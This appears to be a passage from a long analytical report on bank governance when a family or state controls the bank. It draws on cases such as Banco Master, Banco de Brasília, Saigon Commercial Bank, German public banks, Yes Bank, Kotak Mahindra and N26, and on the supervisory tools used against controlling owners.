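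The failure led to the largest payout in the guarantee fund's history. Último Segundo puts the fund's cost at R$54.8 billion for Master and the companies linked to Vorcaro, including R$28.8 billion to about 570,500 creditors of Banco Master itself. The fund had already spent R$4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, while Master was still open. Total losses were higher, at R$76 billion, because the fund did not cover everyone. Pension schemes for state and municipal employees, for example, lost more than R$4 billion.

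The central bank told auditors, and wrote in its own report, that it waited because it hoped for a private buyer, which it thought would cost the public less than a forced closure. Many customers of one Master company had low incomes and lived in small towns, with an average balance of R$300. Vorcaro also says he was negotiating a rescue by outside investors in late 2024. These arguments may have been reasonable in 2022, but they weakened with each notice that failed to change the bank's conduct, and the central bank let another six months pass after its own deadline.

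Brazilian rules from 2017 require banks to appoint a risk director, and larger banks to have a risk committee. Public accounts of the Banco Master case do not show what its risk director saw or advised, or whether anyone in the risk function refused a transaction. They do show that the bank's leaders had received repeated written warnings, so a risk officer who raised the central bank's concerns would have told the owner nothing new.

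Reporting to the supervisor may also have been less safe than it should have been. The central bank has removed a former director of supervision and a former head of its banking supervision department while investigators examine whether they took payments from Master's owner and did the bank favours. If the suspicions prove correct, an employee who reported the bank might have been reporting to an official whom its owner was paying. Investigators also allege payments to a senator who discussed a proposal to raise the guarantee from R$250,000 to R$1 million. A higher guarantee would have protected larger savers who held Master's certificates without making the bank any safer.

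### Baoshang Bank and Saigon Commercial Bank

In May 2019, Chinese authorities took over Baoshang Bank in Inner Mongolia. Its owner was Tomorrow Holdings, the business group of the financier Xiao Jianhua. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover team, published an unusually frank account in the journal *China Finance* in 2020.

Zhou reported that Tomorrow and its affiliates held 89% of the bank's shares, spread among many companies. Between 2005 and 2019 the group used 209 shell companies to obtain 347 loans, all of which went bad, and it owed 156 billion yuan on them.

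Zhou wrote that Baoshang's shareholders' meeting, board of directors and supervisory board existed in form only, while the chairman made the decisions and the main shareholder used the bank as a source of cash. He also described local regulators who took bribes and interfered in the bank's appointments, so an employee who went to the authorities could not count on an honest hearing. The loans to the shell companies continued for fifteen years.

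Zhou wrote as an official of the institution that had taken charge of the bank, and he blamed its former managers, its owner and the local regulators. His figures on the loans are more useful than his account of people's motives, because his team controlled the bank's files.

An owner can control a bank without holding a post there, as happened at Saigon Commercial Bank. Vietnamese law at the time barred individuals from owning more than 5% of a bank and required every bank to have a risk management committee under its board. A court in Ho Chi Minh City found in April 2024 that the property developer Truong My Lan controlled more than 91% of the bank's shares through relatives, associates and companies.

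Companies connected with Lan received about 93% of the bank's lending between 2012 and 2022. The court found that she had placed trusted people in senior posts and paid them well to approve the loans. Many of the borrowers were shell companies, and appraisers exaggerated the value of the collateral. The bank had the required committee, but Lan was not officially its owner, so any limit on lending to related parties depended on someone disclosing that she controlled the bank.

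Inspectors from Vietnam's central bank found serious problems, but the head of the inspection team took $5.2 million in bribes to hide them. The court sentenced her to life in prison and Lan to death. An appeal court upheld Lan's death sentence in December 2024. Vietnam abolished the death penalty for embezzlement the following year, which reduced Lan's sentence to life in prison.

Both cases come from countries where courts and the press have limited independence from the ruling party, and outsiders cannot easily check the official findings. But the findings match the PrivatBank record on how the owner got the money: the bank lent it to companies whose connection with the owner was hidden, and the loans were approved by employees whose jobs depended on the owner.

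### Failures are a biased sample

Inquiries are held after banks fail, so they examine banks where every internal check has broken down. If risk functions usually restrain owners, the cases where they succeed will not appear in a judgment or a parliamentary report.

A made-up example shows how little one can learn from the failures alone. Suppose owners ask their banks for 1,000 harmful loans, and one in ten of the loans the banks make destroys the bank that made it.

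| | Risk functions are strong | Risk functions are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loans requested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans the risk function stops | 900 | 100 |
| Loans the bank makes | 100 | 900 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 90 |
| Failures in which the risk function stopped the fatal loan | 0 | 0 |

The last row would be the same in both columns whatever the numbers above it. More banks fail when risk functions are weak, but an investigator would also need to know how many loans owners had requested, which nobody records.

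The public record is also biased towards diversion over excessive risk, because victims of fraud want their money back and prosecutors want convictions. An owner who pushed a bank into reckless property lending without committing fraud might prompt only a short supervisory report.

These five banks show that a credit committee, an audit or a legally required risk committee may not be enough to stop a determined owner. The inquiries found that owners got round their banks' controls through means such as separate approval channels, hidden ownership and power over jobs. Supervisors can look for these methods, although the inquiries do not show how common they are.

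### Family banks that lasted

The Botín family has great influence over Santander, the Spanish bank, but owns only about 1% of its shares, too few to choose the board. Members of the family have chaired the bank for most of the past century, and Ana Botín succeeded her father within a day of his death in 2014. Santander is therefore not evidence about controlling owners in the sense used here, though it is often cited as proof that family leadership can work.

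Sweden's SEB is a closer match. The Wallenberg family founded its predecessor in 1856. Today foundations led by the family hold about 50% of the votes and 23% of the capital in a listed company, Investor, which holds about 21% of SEB. On the method that Caprio and colleagues used, the foundations control about 21% of SEB's votes, while their cash-flow rights are much smaller:

cash-flow rights = 0.23 × 0.21 = 0.05, or 5%

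SEB has survived despite these excess control rights of about 16 percentage points. During Sweden's banking crisis of the early 1990s, it applied for government support but withdrew the application after its shareholders supplied new capital. This is consistent with a cautious owner protecting its reputation, but Sweden's strong courts and the government's guarantee of all its banks' debts may also explain the outcome.

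Two families control Itaú Unibanco, Brazil's largest private bank, through a joint holding company that has just over half of the bank's voting shares. Itaú has operated for decades under the same central bank that supervised Banco Master. Brazilian banks can therefore survive under family control, and the quality of the supervisor cannot by itself explain why Master failed.

None of these banks provides clear evidence about risk functions. Itaú Unibanco and SEB have professional risk staff and board committees, but their owners may also have wanted low risk. Picking survivors also biases the comparison, because it leaves out failed banks that had the same type of ownership and committees. A fair comparison would start with every family-controlled bank in a country at a given date and follow all of them.

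### Missing cases of an owner overruled

There appears to be no well-documented public case in which a bank's risk committee or chief risk officer stopped a loan or gamble that a controlling owner clearly wanted. Such a case would need evidence of the owner's request, the refusal and the outcome, and would be more convincing if the person who refused was still in the job a year later.

The absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a successful refusal prevents the loss that would have led to an inquiry. Banks also keep their minutes confidential, and supervisors are bound to secrecy about individual banks. Most disagreements probably leave little record because they end before anyone votes, when an owner learns that the CRO will object and withdraws the request or accepts a smaller loan. Some owners may never ask because they expect a refusal.

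If risk officers often defied owners openly, there should be some record of it. Owners sometimes dismiss people who cross them, and dismissed executives sue, talk to journalists or write memoirs. Banks that follow the Basel principles also disclose the removal of a chief risk officer. Family banks have operated for decades in dozens of countries, so the lack of even a few famous examples suggests that risk officers rarely win an open conflict with an owner. It is much weaker evidence of how often they change an owner's mind in private.

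The closest thing to an internal check in the five failures came from a member of the owning family. José Maria Ricciardi, Salgado's cousin, ran the BES group's investment bank. In November 2013 he refused to support Salgado's leadership, and he later told the parliamentary inquiry that he had also taken his concerns to the central bank. Ricciardi kept his post, unlike the staff who reportedly objected at PrivatBank. His branch of the family had its own votes in the holding companies, which gave him protection that no CRO has. Even so, Salgado remained chief executive for another eight months.

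## What happened inside state-linked banks

The government of Brazil's Federal District, the territory around the capital, controls Banco de Brasília, the main buyer of Banco Master's loans. Banco de Brasília had no founder or family who could overrule its risk staff, yet it kept buying loans after its own employees warned of fraud. Governments and families want different things from a bank, and different people pay when it loses money.

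### A government as owner

A family mostly wants its bank to make money, for the bank or for the family's other companies. A government may want jobs in a declining region, cheap mortgages before an election or a rescue for a local employer. Some of these aims are legitimate, and a parliament may have written them into the bank's statutes. They complicate a chief risk officer's work, because a loan with a poor return may serve a lawful aim or be a minister's favour to a friend.

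Taxpayers bear the losses, often without noticing until the government has to supply new capital. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) cites an IMF estimate for the Landesbanken, large regional banks owned mainly by Germany's states and local savings banks. By that estimate, from the early 1990s these banks cost taxpayers about 0.25% of GDP a year in returns the money could have earned elsewhere. Voters can remove a government, but few choose a party because of a regional bank's results.

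A government may also control the supervisor. If a finance minister votes the state's shares and sets the supervisor's budget, an inspector who criticises the bank is also criticising the minister who controls that budget. Regional ownership partly avoids this problem. The politicians closest to the Landesbanken, the Spanish savings banks and Banco de Brasília were mostly regional or local, while national authorities supervised the banks. These cases therefore show state control under fairly favourable conditions, and the Chinese banks are a harder test.

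### Directors of German public banks

German banks have a management board, which runs the bank, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Hau and Thum studied the supervisory boards of the 29 largest German banks, 13 of them mainly state-owned and 16 private. They looked up the careers of 593 board members and asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each one, three on education, six on experience in finance and five on management. The table gives some of the answers for members who represented the owners rather than employees.

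| Experience in finance | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Has worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Has worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Has worked in American financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Average score on the six finance questions | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Hau and Thum trace most of the gap to state banks' boards being filled with politicians and civil servants, who had almost no financial experience.

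They then added up the losses that 25 of the banks reported from the start of 2007 to September 2008, when many German banks lost heavily on American mortgage securities. State banks lost much more than private banks of similar size. The paper describes the gap both as three times the losses and as 73% to 110% higher losses. The percentages come from reading the estimates, 0.734 to 1.106, directly as percentages, but the model uses the logarithm of losses, so the estimates need converting:

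state bank losses ÷ private bank losses = e^0.734 to e^1.106 = 2.1 to 3.0

State banks therefore lost two to three times as much as comparable private banks.

Banks whose directors had more financial experience lost less. Where a board's financial experience was one standard deviation higher, losses were about 37% smaller relative to assets (the paper reports 46%, for the same reason). Directors' education and general management experience were not significantly related to losses.

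A reckless chief executive might prefer directors who ask few questions, so risk-taking could lead to a weak board rather than result from it. Hau and Thum therefore predicted each board's competence from state ownership and the share of politicians on the board, neither of which a chief executive controls. The link between weak boards and losses held, but the method assumes that state ownership increases losses only by weakening the board, which is doubtful. German governments guaranteed the debts that public banks took on until 2005, so these banks could borrow cheaply. Hau and Thum dismiss this explanation because state banks had less debt relative to their equity than private banks did. However, a bank can put cheaply borrowed money into riskier assets without borrowing more in total.

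Pay is a less likely explanation. Executives at state banks earned only about 9.5% less than those at private banks of similar size, and the difference was not statistically significant. Low profitability may have contributed. In the years before the crisis, state banks made about €40,000 of profit per employee, compared with €200,000 at private banks. This difference was not statistically significant either, but it fits the suggestion that state banks' managers bought risky securities to make up for poor earnings.

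The German losses seem more likely to have come from managers taking risks their boards did not understand than from state owners pursuing their own interests. A state premier gains no votes from mortgages in Florida, and political pressure should have pushed the banks towards local borrowers. A competent risk committee could have alerted the owner to risks that the owner didn't know about and had reason to stop. A family with its fortune in the bank might have asked more questions itself.

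Since 2009, German law has required supervisory boards to have the knowledge needed for their work. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) scored board competence again at the 17 banks that remained in 2023. Scores had risen slightly, but public banks were still far behind private ones. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, has rejected very few board candidates since 2010. The low scores at public banks make it hard to believe that this is because banks stopped proposing unsuitable people.

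### Chairmen of Spanish savings banks

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders. Regional and local governments, depositors, employees and founding institutions filled the seats on their governing bodies, and the chairmen usually had executive power. Politicians often held seats meant for depositors or employees, so the official number of political seats understated how many they held.

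Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, compared the backgrounds of the chairmen who had led each bank since 2001 with the bank's loans after the property boom ended. If a bank had several chairmen in that period, they averaged the chairmen's backgrounds, weighted by time in office. The table shows the estimated difference each feature made, in percentage points, after adjusting for the other two features and the bank's size.

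| Chairman's background | Bad loans, July 2009 (37 banks) | Property loans as a share of all loans, 2007 (30 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate study | 1.0 lower | 5.9 lower |
| Experience in banking | 1.2 lower | 6.5 lower |
| Earlier public office | 0.8 higher (weak evidence) | No significant difference |

Bad loans averaged about 4% of the total at these banks, so a difference of one percentage point is large. The result for public office is the least reliable, because the estimate fell to about 0.5 points and was not significant when Cuñat and Garicano looked at public office without the other two features.

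Cuñat and Garicano found no clear overall relation between bad loans and the presence of politicians on the board. However, the three Basque savings banks had lent cautiously despite having some of the most political boards in Spain. After allowing for this, banks whose boards had 10 percentage points more politicians had a share of bad loans about 0.2 percentage points higher. Board seats held by founders were more clearly linked to better loans. Cuñat and Garicano suggest that this pattern may mean boards were too weak to restrain a chairman, whoever sat on them.

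The evidence does not prove that the chairmen caused the losses. A region that treated its savings bank as a source of favours might have chosen a retired politician to run it, and the bank might have lent badly under anyone. But the worse-performing banks had not earned more during the boom, which counts against the idea that their chairmen had knowingly taken more risk for a higher return.

The study also left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which the Bank of Spain had taken over. The savings bank reported that 17.3% of its loans were bad, after a jump of more than 8 percentage points during the months of the takeover. Cuñat and Garicano blamed different accounting standards for the jump and thought the figure was not comparable with the others. When they included the savings bank, the result for postgraduate study was no longer significant. The jump suggests that savings banks still under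 their own managers may have had more bad loans than they admitted.

### Banco de Brasília's R$750 million limit

At Banco de Brasília, the executive directors could approve purchases of up to R$750 million, while larger ones had to go to the full board of directors. Police examined 25 approvals for purchases from Master, worth R$17.5 billion in total. According to Jovem Pan's *BRB pagou bilhões ao Master mesmo após alertas internos, aponta PF*, 21 of these were for exactly R$750 million, adding up to R$15.75 billion, or 90% of the total. Mexican rules that set a threshold for each loan left a similar gap.

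No court has yet ruled on whether anyone at the bank committed a crime. The account comes from police, press reports and an investigation that the bank's new managers commissioned from the law firm Machado Meyer, with help from Kroll. VEJA's *Diretoria do BRB 'abdicou' de controles* reports that police have formally accused 15 people, including Vorcaro and Paulo Henrique Costa, the bank's president at the time. Investigators allege that Vorcaro gave Costa six luxury properties worth R$146.5 million and had already paid for about half. Folha de Pernambuco's *BRB afasta ex-diretores após investigação do Banco Master* reports that Costa is in prison and denies wrongdoing.

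The bank's procedures required technical opinions on each purchase. Police say that in 22 purchases, worth R$7.63 billion, the bank paid before at least one of these opinions was complete. They also say that the executive directors relied on spreadsheets from Master and waived checks that the loans existed, that employers had registered the deductions from borrowers' wages, and that the repayments matched the loans. The contract allowed independent audits, but the bank made no systematic checks for almost the whole period.

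Some staff who reviewed the loans had little chance of finding problems. Folha de Pernambuco's *Auditoria no BRB apura falhas de governança que facilitaram compras de carteiras* cites a person familiar with the bank's investigation, who described an inexperienced employee assessing a portfolio worth millions in three hours on Christmas Eve 2024. The stated reason for the rush was that the bank would otherwise lose the deal.

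Others identified the problem in an internal report on 4 April 2025, about a week after the bank announced its plan to buy part of Master. They warned of faulty documents, missing proof that the loans existed and a risk of fraud.

| After the warning | Paid to Master |
|---|---|
| Between the April report and the final report in May | R$3.04 billion |
| After the final report | R$2.19 billion |

The April report is the best evidence from any of these banks that employees identified a harmful transaction while there was still time to stop it. Those employees had no power to stop the payments.

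*Ex-presidente do BRB montou central de poder paralelo* (Sallum, 2026) describes the final report of the bank's own investigation. The report concludes that Costa split the purchases to keep them from the board of directors and created a climate of intimidation and retaliation against staff whose technical opinions differed. According to the report, he also knew of the missing documents by 5 May 2025 but neither stopped the purchases nor informed the bank's governance bodies or the central bank.

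The same report describes several people as part of Costa's trusted circle, including the executive director for control and risk and the chair of the board, who also led the audit committee. Basel principles advise against the same person chairing the board and the audit committee. If the report is right, employees who raised concerns with the head of risk or the audit committee would have been raising them with people close to Costa. The public findings do not describe a vote by any board risk committee, and the accusations against these officials have not been proved. The Federal District's audit court has provisionally frozen up to R$2.76 billion of assets belonging to Costa and others in the group.

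The bank later suspended five employees, including the former heads of finance and of control and risk, in a step it called precautionary, as Bernardes (2026) reports in *BRB afasta ex-diretores envolvidos no caso Master*. The five had lost their senior posts at the end of 2025 but still worked in branches, because they had joined the bank through public competitions that gave them secure employment. That security protected their jobs and salaries but not their senior positions, so it did not give them the fourth power, the power to stay in post. A president could still move an objector to a post with little influence.

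The supervisor may also have received unreliable information. Gullino (2026) reports in *Vorcaro revisou e aprovou comunicados do BRB ao Banco Central* that, according to police, a firm working for Master drafted Banco de Brasília's letters to the central bank, and Vorcaro reviewed and approved them. If so, Master, the seller, helped write the buyer's explanations of the sale.

What the owner wanted is less clear. In Correio Braziliense's *BRB afirma ter sido vítima de atos criminosos no caso Master* (2026), the bank calls itself a victim and asks the public not to confuse it with its former managers. That account is convenient for the Federal District, which controlled the bank under both the old and new managers. The district's governor publicly supported buying Master, and its legislature authorised the purchase in August 2025. This support does not show that either knew the loans were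 false, and a government could honestly have wanted a bigger regional bank. Still, a risk officer who opposed the deal would have gone against the owner's declared policy as well as the bank's president.

Directors representing minority shareholders might not have helped either, because they are a safeguard only if those shareholders are not also selling the bank its loans. Banco de Brasília's investigators found signs that Vorcaro and funds linked to Master, which sold it loans, had irregularly acquired shares in the bank.

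By September 2026, Banco de Brasília had not published its 2025 results, and the Federal District was waiting for a R$6.6 billion loan from the deposit guarantee fund to repair the bank's finances. The central bank, which does not answer to the district's governor, finally blocked the acquisition of Master.

### Party committees in Chinese state banks

China's large state banks have boards, risk committees, chief risk officers and independent directors, much as the Basel principles recommend. Each also has a Chinese Communist Party committee, whose members include the bank's most senior executives.

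The Chinese regulator's 2021 corporate governance standards require state-owned banks to write the Party committee's role into their articles of association. The Party committee must discuss major business and management matters before the board or senior managers decide them. One person should normally serve as both the committee's secretary and the chair of the board. The articles of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets, have combined the two posts since 2017. They also require the board to hear the Party committee's views before deciding major issues.

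Suppose the government wants more credit for property developers and ICBC considers raising its limit on lending to them. The Party committee discusses the proposal first, with the chair and the bank's president taking part. The risk committee can then examine the figures and advise the board, which still has the legal authority to decide. But by the time the board meets, its chair has already led the discussion that shaped the proposal. An independent director from outside the Party can vote against it, but without having heard that discussion.

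The 2021 standards are also weaker than the Basel principles on the risk committee. In principle, at least a third of its members must be independent, whereas the Basel Committee wants a majority. The standards require independent chairs for the audit, nomination, pay and related-party committees, but not for the risk committee. They therefore protect a bank better against a shareholder's private dealings than against a state that wants it to take more risk.

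The Party also selects the leaders of the largest state banks and of the financial regulator. In 2023 it created a Central Financial Commission to direct policy for the whole financial system. The Basel Committee recommends separating the officials who own banks from those who supervise them. Different departments can hold these roles, but the Party's top leaders have authority over both.

The arrangement may still restrain individual managers, because Party discipline inspectors can investigate a powerful executive whom no colleague would dare to report. They investigated Liu Liange, who had been chairman and Party secretary of the Bank of China. In November 2024 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking more than 121 million yuan in bribes and illegally granting 3.3 billion yuan in loans. Because he had led both the board and the Party committee, neither was well placed to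 stop him. The inspectors answered to the Party leadership, so they could check managers but not the owner.

Research has not isolated the effect of these Party committees, partly because all the large state banks have one, which leaves no similar banks for comparison. Jin and Mamatzakis (2018), whose results Hau and colleagues summarise, studied 20 Chinese banks from 2008 to 2016. Banks with more politically connected directors were less efficient but not clearly less profitable, while those whose directors had experience in financial markets were more efficient and more profitable. The study measured directors' backgrounds and did not test the committees' influence.

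### State shares at arm's length

A government can own a large part of a bank without running it. Norway's state holds 34% of DNB, the country's largest bank. The stake dates from the rescue of DNB's predecessor in the banking crisis of the early 1990s. The trade ministry manages the shares and votes them at shareholders' meetings, while the finance ministry oversees the bank supervisor. Ministers do not sit on the board, and the state's ownership policy leaves business decisions to the directors and managers. The stake is just large enough to block changes that need a two-thirds majority, such as some mergers, which helps the government keep the head office in Norway.

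Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, holds a little under 30% of DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia. Temasek says it does not direct the business decisions of the companies it invests in. The owner and the supervisor are less separate than in Norway, because a government minister usually chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises DBS.

DNB and DBS are both profitable and neither has needed a rescue in recent decades, but both have had control failures. Norway's supervisor fined DNB 400 million kroner in 2021 for weak safeguards against money laundering. After DBS's digital services failed repeatedly, Singapore's supervisor barred the bank in 2023 from making new acquisitions or non-essential technology changes for six months. Both supervisors were willing to penalise a bank whose largest shareholder was the state.

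Norway and Singapore also have capable civil services and low corruption, which might have kept the banks sound under another arrangement. But good institutions did not prevent Norway's leading private banks from failing in the crisis that gave the state its DNB shares. Germany also has strong courts and a professional civil service, yet its public banks lost two to three times as much as private ones under the same national supervisor. The German comparison is the best evidence that the way a state exercises its ownership matters in itself, although it does not show how much of the difference came from the choice of directors and how much from the old guarantees.

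Legally arm's-length ownership does not guarantee a bank's independence. China holds much of its stake in the large banks through Central Huijin, a state investment company that looks like Temasek on an ownership chart, but the Party still chooses the banks' leaders. Brazil's 2016 law on state companies bars ministers and party officials from their boards and requires an audit committee, but Banco de Brasília was subject to that law when it bought Master's loans.

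DNB and DBS also differ from these banks in the size of the state's stake. Private shareholders own about two thirds of each, so a minister who wanted to replace a director who resisted them might need those shareholders' votes. Where the state owns a majority, a bank's independence depends largely on ministers keeping a promise not to interfere, which a new government can withdraw. The success of DNB and DBS is therefore weak evidence that the same rules would work elsewhere. A better test would follow a bank whose government stopped choosing politically connected directors but kept the same stake, and compare it with similar banks in the same country.

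## What happened when supervisors acted against the owner

Brazil's central bank blocked Banco de Brasília's purchase of Banco Master by using its power to decide who could own the bank. It did not need the consent of a board, a risk committee or the Federal District. Supervisors have several other tools that work even when the directors are loyal to the owner. Some apply to the owner's shares, votes or job, while others apply to the bank and make it harder or less profitable for the owner to carry on as before.

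| Tool | What triggers it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of large shareholdings | A plan to acquire a large stake (in the EU, 10% of a bank's votes or capital, or enough for significant influence, and again at 20%, 30% and 50%) | The buyer |
| Suitability tests for directors and executives | An appointment or reappointment, or new evidence about someone in post | Usually the bank or the person |
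| Suspension of voting rights, sometimes with an order to sell | Evidence that the owner is unfit or is harming the bank | The owner |
| Ownership cap | A stake above a fixed percentage | The owner or the bank |
| Limit on a founder's years as chief executive | The end of the permitted period | The bank or the founder, though the dates leave little to dispute |
| Special monitor | Serious weaknesses in a bank's controls | The bank |
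| Growth cap | Controls that have not kept up with growth | The bank |

The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the European rules on buyers in *Fininvest v ECB and Others* (2024). The rules favour the applicant by treating a purchase as approved if the supervisor does not object in writing within the assessment period. The supervisor can object only on listed grounds, such as the buyer's reputation or finances, or because the buyer supplied incomplete information.

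The right to appeal depends on whom the order addresses. In 2019 the same court held that shareholders of Trasta Komercbanka, a Latvian bank, could not themselves challenge the withdrawal of its licence, although the bank could. A founder who controls the bank's managers can therefore have the bank appeal a growth cap, but a founder with a minority stake may have no way to contest it if the managers accept it.

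### The founder of Yes Bank

Rana Kapoor co-founded Yes Bank, an Indian private lender, and had run it since 2004. He and his family held 10.66% of the shares, according to Firstpost's *RBI trims Rana Kapoor's term as Yes Bank CEO* (2018). That makes him a controlling owner by the 10% test that Caprio and colleagues used, but those votes alone were not enough to choose the board. Much of his influence came from his position as founder and chief executive.

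Indian banks need approval from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and bank supervisor, to appoint or reappoint a chief executive. In June 2018 Yes Bank's shareholders approved another three-year term for Kapoor. On 30 August, two days before his current term ended, the Reserve Bank let him continue "till further notice", as Quartz's *India's central bank has booted yet another top banker* reports. In a letter dated 17 September, it told the bank that he could stay only until 31 January 2019, according to Business Standard's *RBI trims Rana Kapoor's term as Yes Bank CEO*.

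Yes Bank's full board asked the Reserve Bank to let the founder, Rana Kapoor, stay until September 2019. The Reserve Bank refused, as BloombergQuint's *RBI Denies Yes Bank's Request For Extension Of Rana Kapoor's Term* reports. It gave no public reason for ending his term, and the bank's shares fell by about 30% on the news, according to Oman Observer's *India's Yes Bank told to find new CEO by February 1, 2019* (2018). Only the supervisor insisted that he leave, whatever the bank's risk committee may have advised.

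The Reserve Bank had some grounds for concern, because its inspectors had found about 49 billion rupees of bad loans at Yes Bank in March 2016, when the bank had reported 7.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Billionaire Bank Founder Falls Foul of India Bad-Debt Battle* (2018) presents Kapoor's removal as part of a wider campaign against poor lending. According to Euromoney's *India*, by 2018 the Reserve Bank was also worried about Yes Bank's capital and its loans to non-bank finance companies.

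Kapoor's departure did not save the bank. Its total capital fell from 17.4% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2018 to 4.1% a year later, and its core equity capital fell from 9.1% to 0.6%. According to Euromoney's figures, almost all of the fall in total capital came in the last three months of 2019. Until then the bank had looked well capitalised, which is consistent with the false-accounts example in the section on statistical comparisons.

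On 5 March 2020 the Reserve Bank replaced Yes Bank's board with an administrator, and the government limited most depositors' withdrawals to 50,000 rupees for about two weeks. State Bank of India, which the government controls, led a rescue with seven private institutions. It bought just under half of Yes Bank and had to keep at least 26% for three years. In 2025 it sold much of that stake to the Japanese bank SMBC.

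Investigators arrested Kapoor within days of the takeover. They allege that Yes Bank bought 37 billion rupees of bonds from the mortgage lender DHFL, which lent 6 billion to a company belonging to his daughters. He denies wrongdoing.

### Did the Reserve Bank act too late?

Yes Bank's loans grew from about 0.56 trillion rupees in March 2014 to about 2 trillion in March 2018. A new chief executive could not undo four years of lending, so Kapoor's removal probably came too late to prevent most of the losses. He stayed in charge for four and a half months after the Reserve Bank's letter. That gave the bank time to look for a successor, but it also let a founder the supervisor no longer wanted keep control of lending and the loan files.

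The Reserve Bank can be criticised more convincingly for acting late than for refusing to let Kapoor stay, because it knew of the hidden bad loans by 2017 and waited for the end of his term. Yes Bank might have survived if he had stayed. The fall in the share price made new capital more expensive to raise, and his successor failed to raise enough despite trying for much of 2019. But a founder who attracts capital while the accounts understate bad loans may only increase the eventual losses.

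### Uday Kotak's shares

The dispute over Kotak Mahindra Bank was about the founder's stake, not the quality of the bank's loans. Uday Kotak had run the bank since it received its licence in 2003, and it had a good reputation for managing risk. But he and his family held about 30% of it, and the Reserve Bank wanted them to cut their stake to 20% by the end of 2018 and 15% by March 2020.

In August 2018 the bank tried to meet the first deadline without a sale of his shares. It issued preference shares, which normally pay a fixed dividend and carry no vote. Its ordinary shares had a total face value of about 9.5 billion rupees, and the new preference shares added 5 billion:

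Kotak's share of total capital = (0.30 × 9.5) ÷ (9.5 + 5) = 0.197, or 19.7%

By this calculation Kotak had met the 20% limit, although he still had about 30% of the votes. The Reserve Bank rejected the method, and in December 2018 the bank sued the regulator in the Bombay High Court.

Kotak's bank and the Reserve Bank settled in early 2020. Kotak agreed to reduce his holding to 26% of the voting shares and to cast no more than 15% of the votes from April that year. The bank dropped its case, so the court never ruled on the Reserve Bank's power to impose the limit or on its method of calculation.

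In November 2021 the Reserve Bank raised the long-term limit on founders' stakes in all private banks from 15% to 26%, the level Kotak had been allowed to keep. Critics can see this as a rich and respected founder having worn down his supervisor. The Reserve Bank might also have concluded that 15% was too low because it gave founders little reason to put more capital into their banks. Its internal working group had recommended the higher limit in 2020.

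The settlement left Kotak with 26% of the cash-flow rights and 15% of the control rights, whereas an owner at the top of a pyramid usually has more control rights than cash-flow rights. A cap on votes can therefore reduce a founder's power over the board while leaving the founder with much to lose if the bank fails. It does not reduce the informal influence of a founder whom everyone in the bank sees as its leader.

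### Twelve years as chief executive

In April 2021 the Reserve Bank limited how long anyone may run a private bank. Chief executives may serve for up to 15 years. Those who are founders or major shareholders may serve for up to 12, which the Reserve Bank can extend to 15. A chief executive who reaches the limit may return to the post only after at least three years with no role in the bank or its group.

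Chief executives already past the limit could finish the term the Reserve Bank had approved. In November 2025 the Reserve Bank merged thousands of its circulars, including those on governance, into a much smaller set of directions. The merger was meant to restate the rules without changing them.

Kotak stepped down in September 2023, four months before his last permitted term ended. The term limit applied only to his executive post, so he stayed on the board as a non-executive director and kept his votes as by far the largest individual shareholder. A similar distinction between executive post and board seat arose at Yes Bank. The Quint, an Indian news site, noted in 2018 that the bank had mentioned only Kapoor's job as chief executive and had not suggested that the Reserve Bank objected to him as a director.

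If the 12-year limit had applied earlier, Kapoor would have had to leave Yes Bank in 2016, when its loans were about half their March 2018 level. But the Reserve Bank could have let him stay until 2019, which is later than he left. A fixed limit makes it harder for a supervisor to put off a decision, and each exception weakens that advantage. The limit also removes good founders along with bad ones, since it requires no evidence of harm.

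### N26's founders and their investors

Valentin Stalf and Maximilian Tayenthal founded N26, an app-based bank in Berlin, in 2013. By 2025 they owned about 20% of it and had special voting rights to veto major decisions, as Sikder (2025) reports in *BaFin Pressure and Investor Disputes Drive N26 Joint CEO Valentin Stalf to Step Aside*. They could not choose the board alone, but their vetoes gave them more protection than ordinary shareholders with the same stake would have had.

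The German supervisor BaFin first used its powers to slow N26's growth. BaFin (2021) attributed the weaknesses in the bank's risk management to rapid expansion and said that slower growth would free resources for checks against money laundering. Its October 2021 order became final a month later, when the period for objections under German law ended. The accounts of later events come from the news site Sifted, Volksstimme's *Bafin* and dpa's *N26-Mitbegründer zieht sich aus operativem Geschäft zurück*.

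| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–June 2021 | BaFin orders better safeguards against money laundering and fines N26 €4.25 million for late reports of suspicious transactions |
| October 2021 | It caps new customers at 50,000 a month and mortgage exposure at €500 million, and appoints a special monitor |
| December 2023 | It raises the customer cap to 60,000 a month |
| 2024 | It fines N26 €9.2 million for late reports in 2022, lifts the customer cap from June, and a special audit finds new weaknesses |
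| September 2025 | Stalf resigns as joint chief executive |
| December 2025 | BaFin's orders for more capital and a ban on new Dutch mortgages become final, it appoints another special monitor, and Tayenthal leaves |
| April 2026 | Mike Dargan, formerly of the Swiss bank UBS, takes over as chief executive |

Stalf said the restrictions had probably cost N26 billions of euros in lost growth, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence. Sifted reports that the bank had been adding 170,000 customers a month. If it would otherwise have kept up that pace, the customer cap prevented about 3.7 million sign-ups by June 2024. N26 had 4.8 million revenue-generating customers at the end of that year. Sifted also reports that the bank spent over €100 million on compliance in two years.

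The cap did not lead to lasting improvements. The 2024 audit and the review of that year's accounts found that N26 was still not properly run, with failings in risk management, complaints handling and lending that BaFin described as serious. The 2021 order had limited mortgages to €500 million, but N26's *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Konzernabschluss* shows €1.2 billion of mortgage loans at the end of 2024 and almost €2 billion a year later. BaFin then restricted new mortgage lending again.

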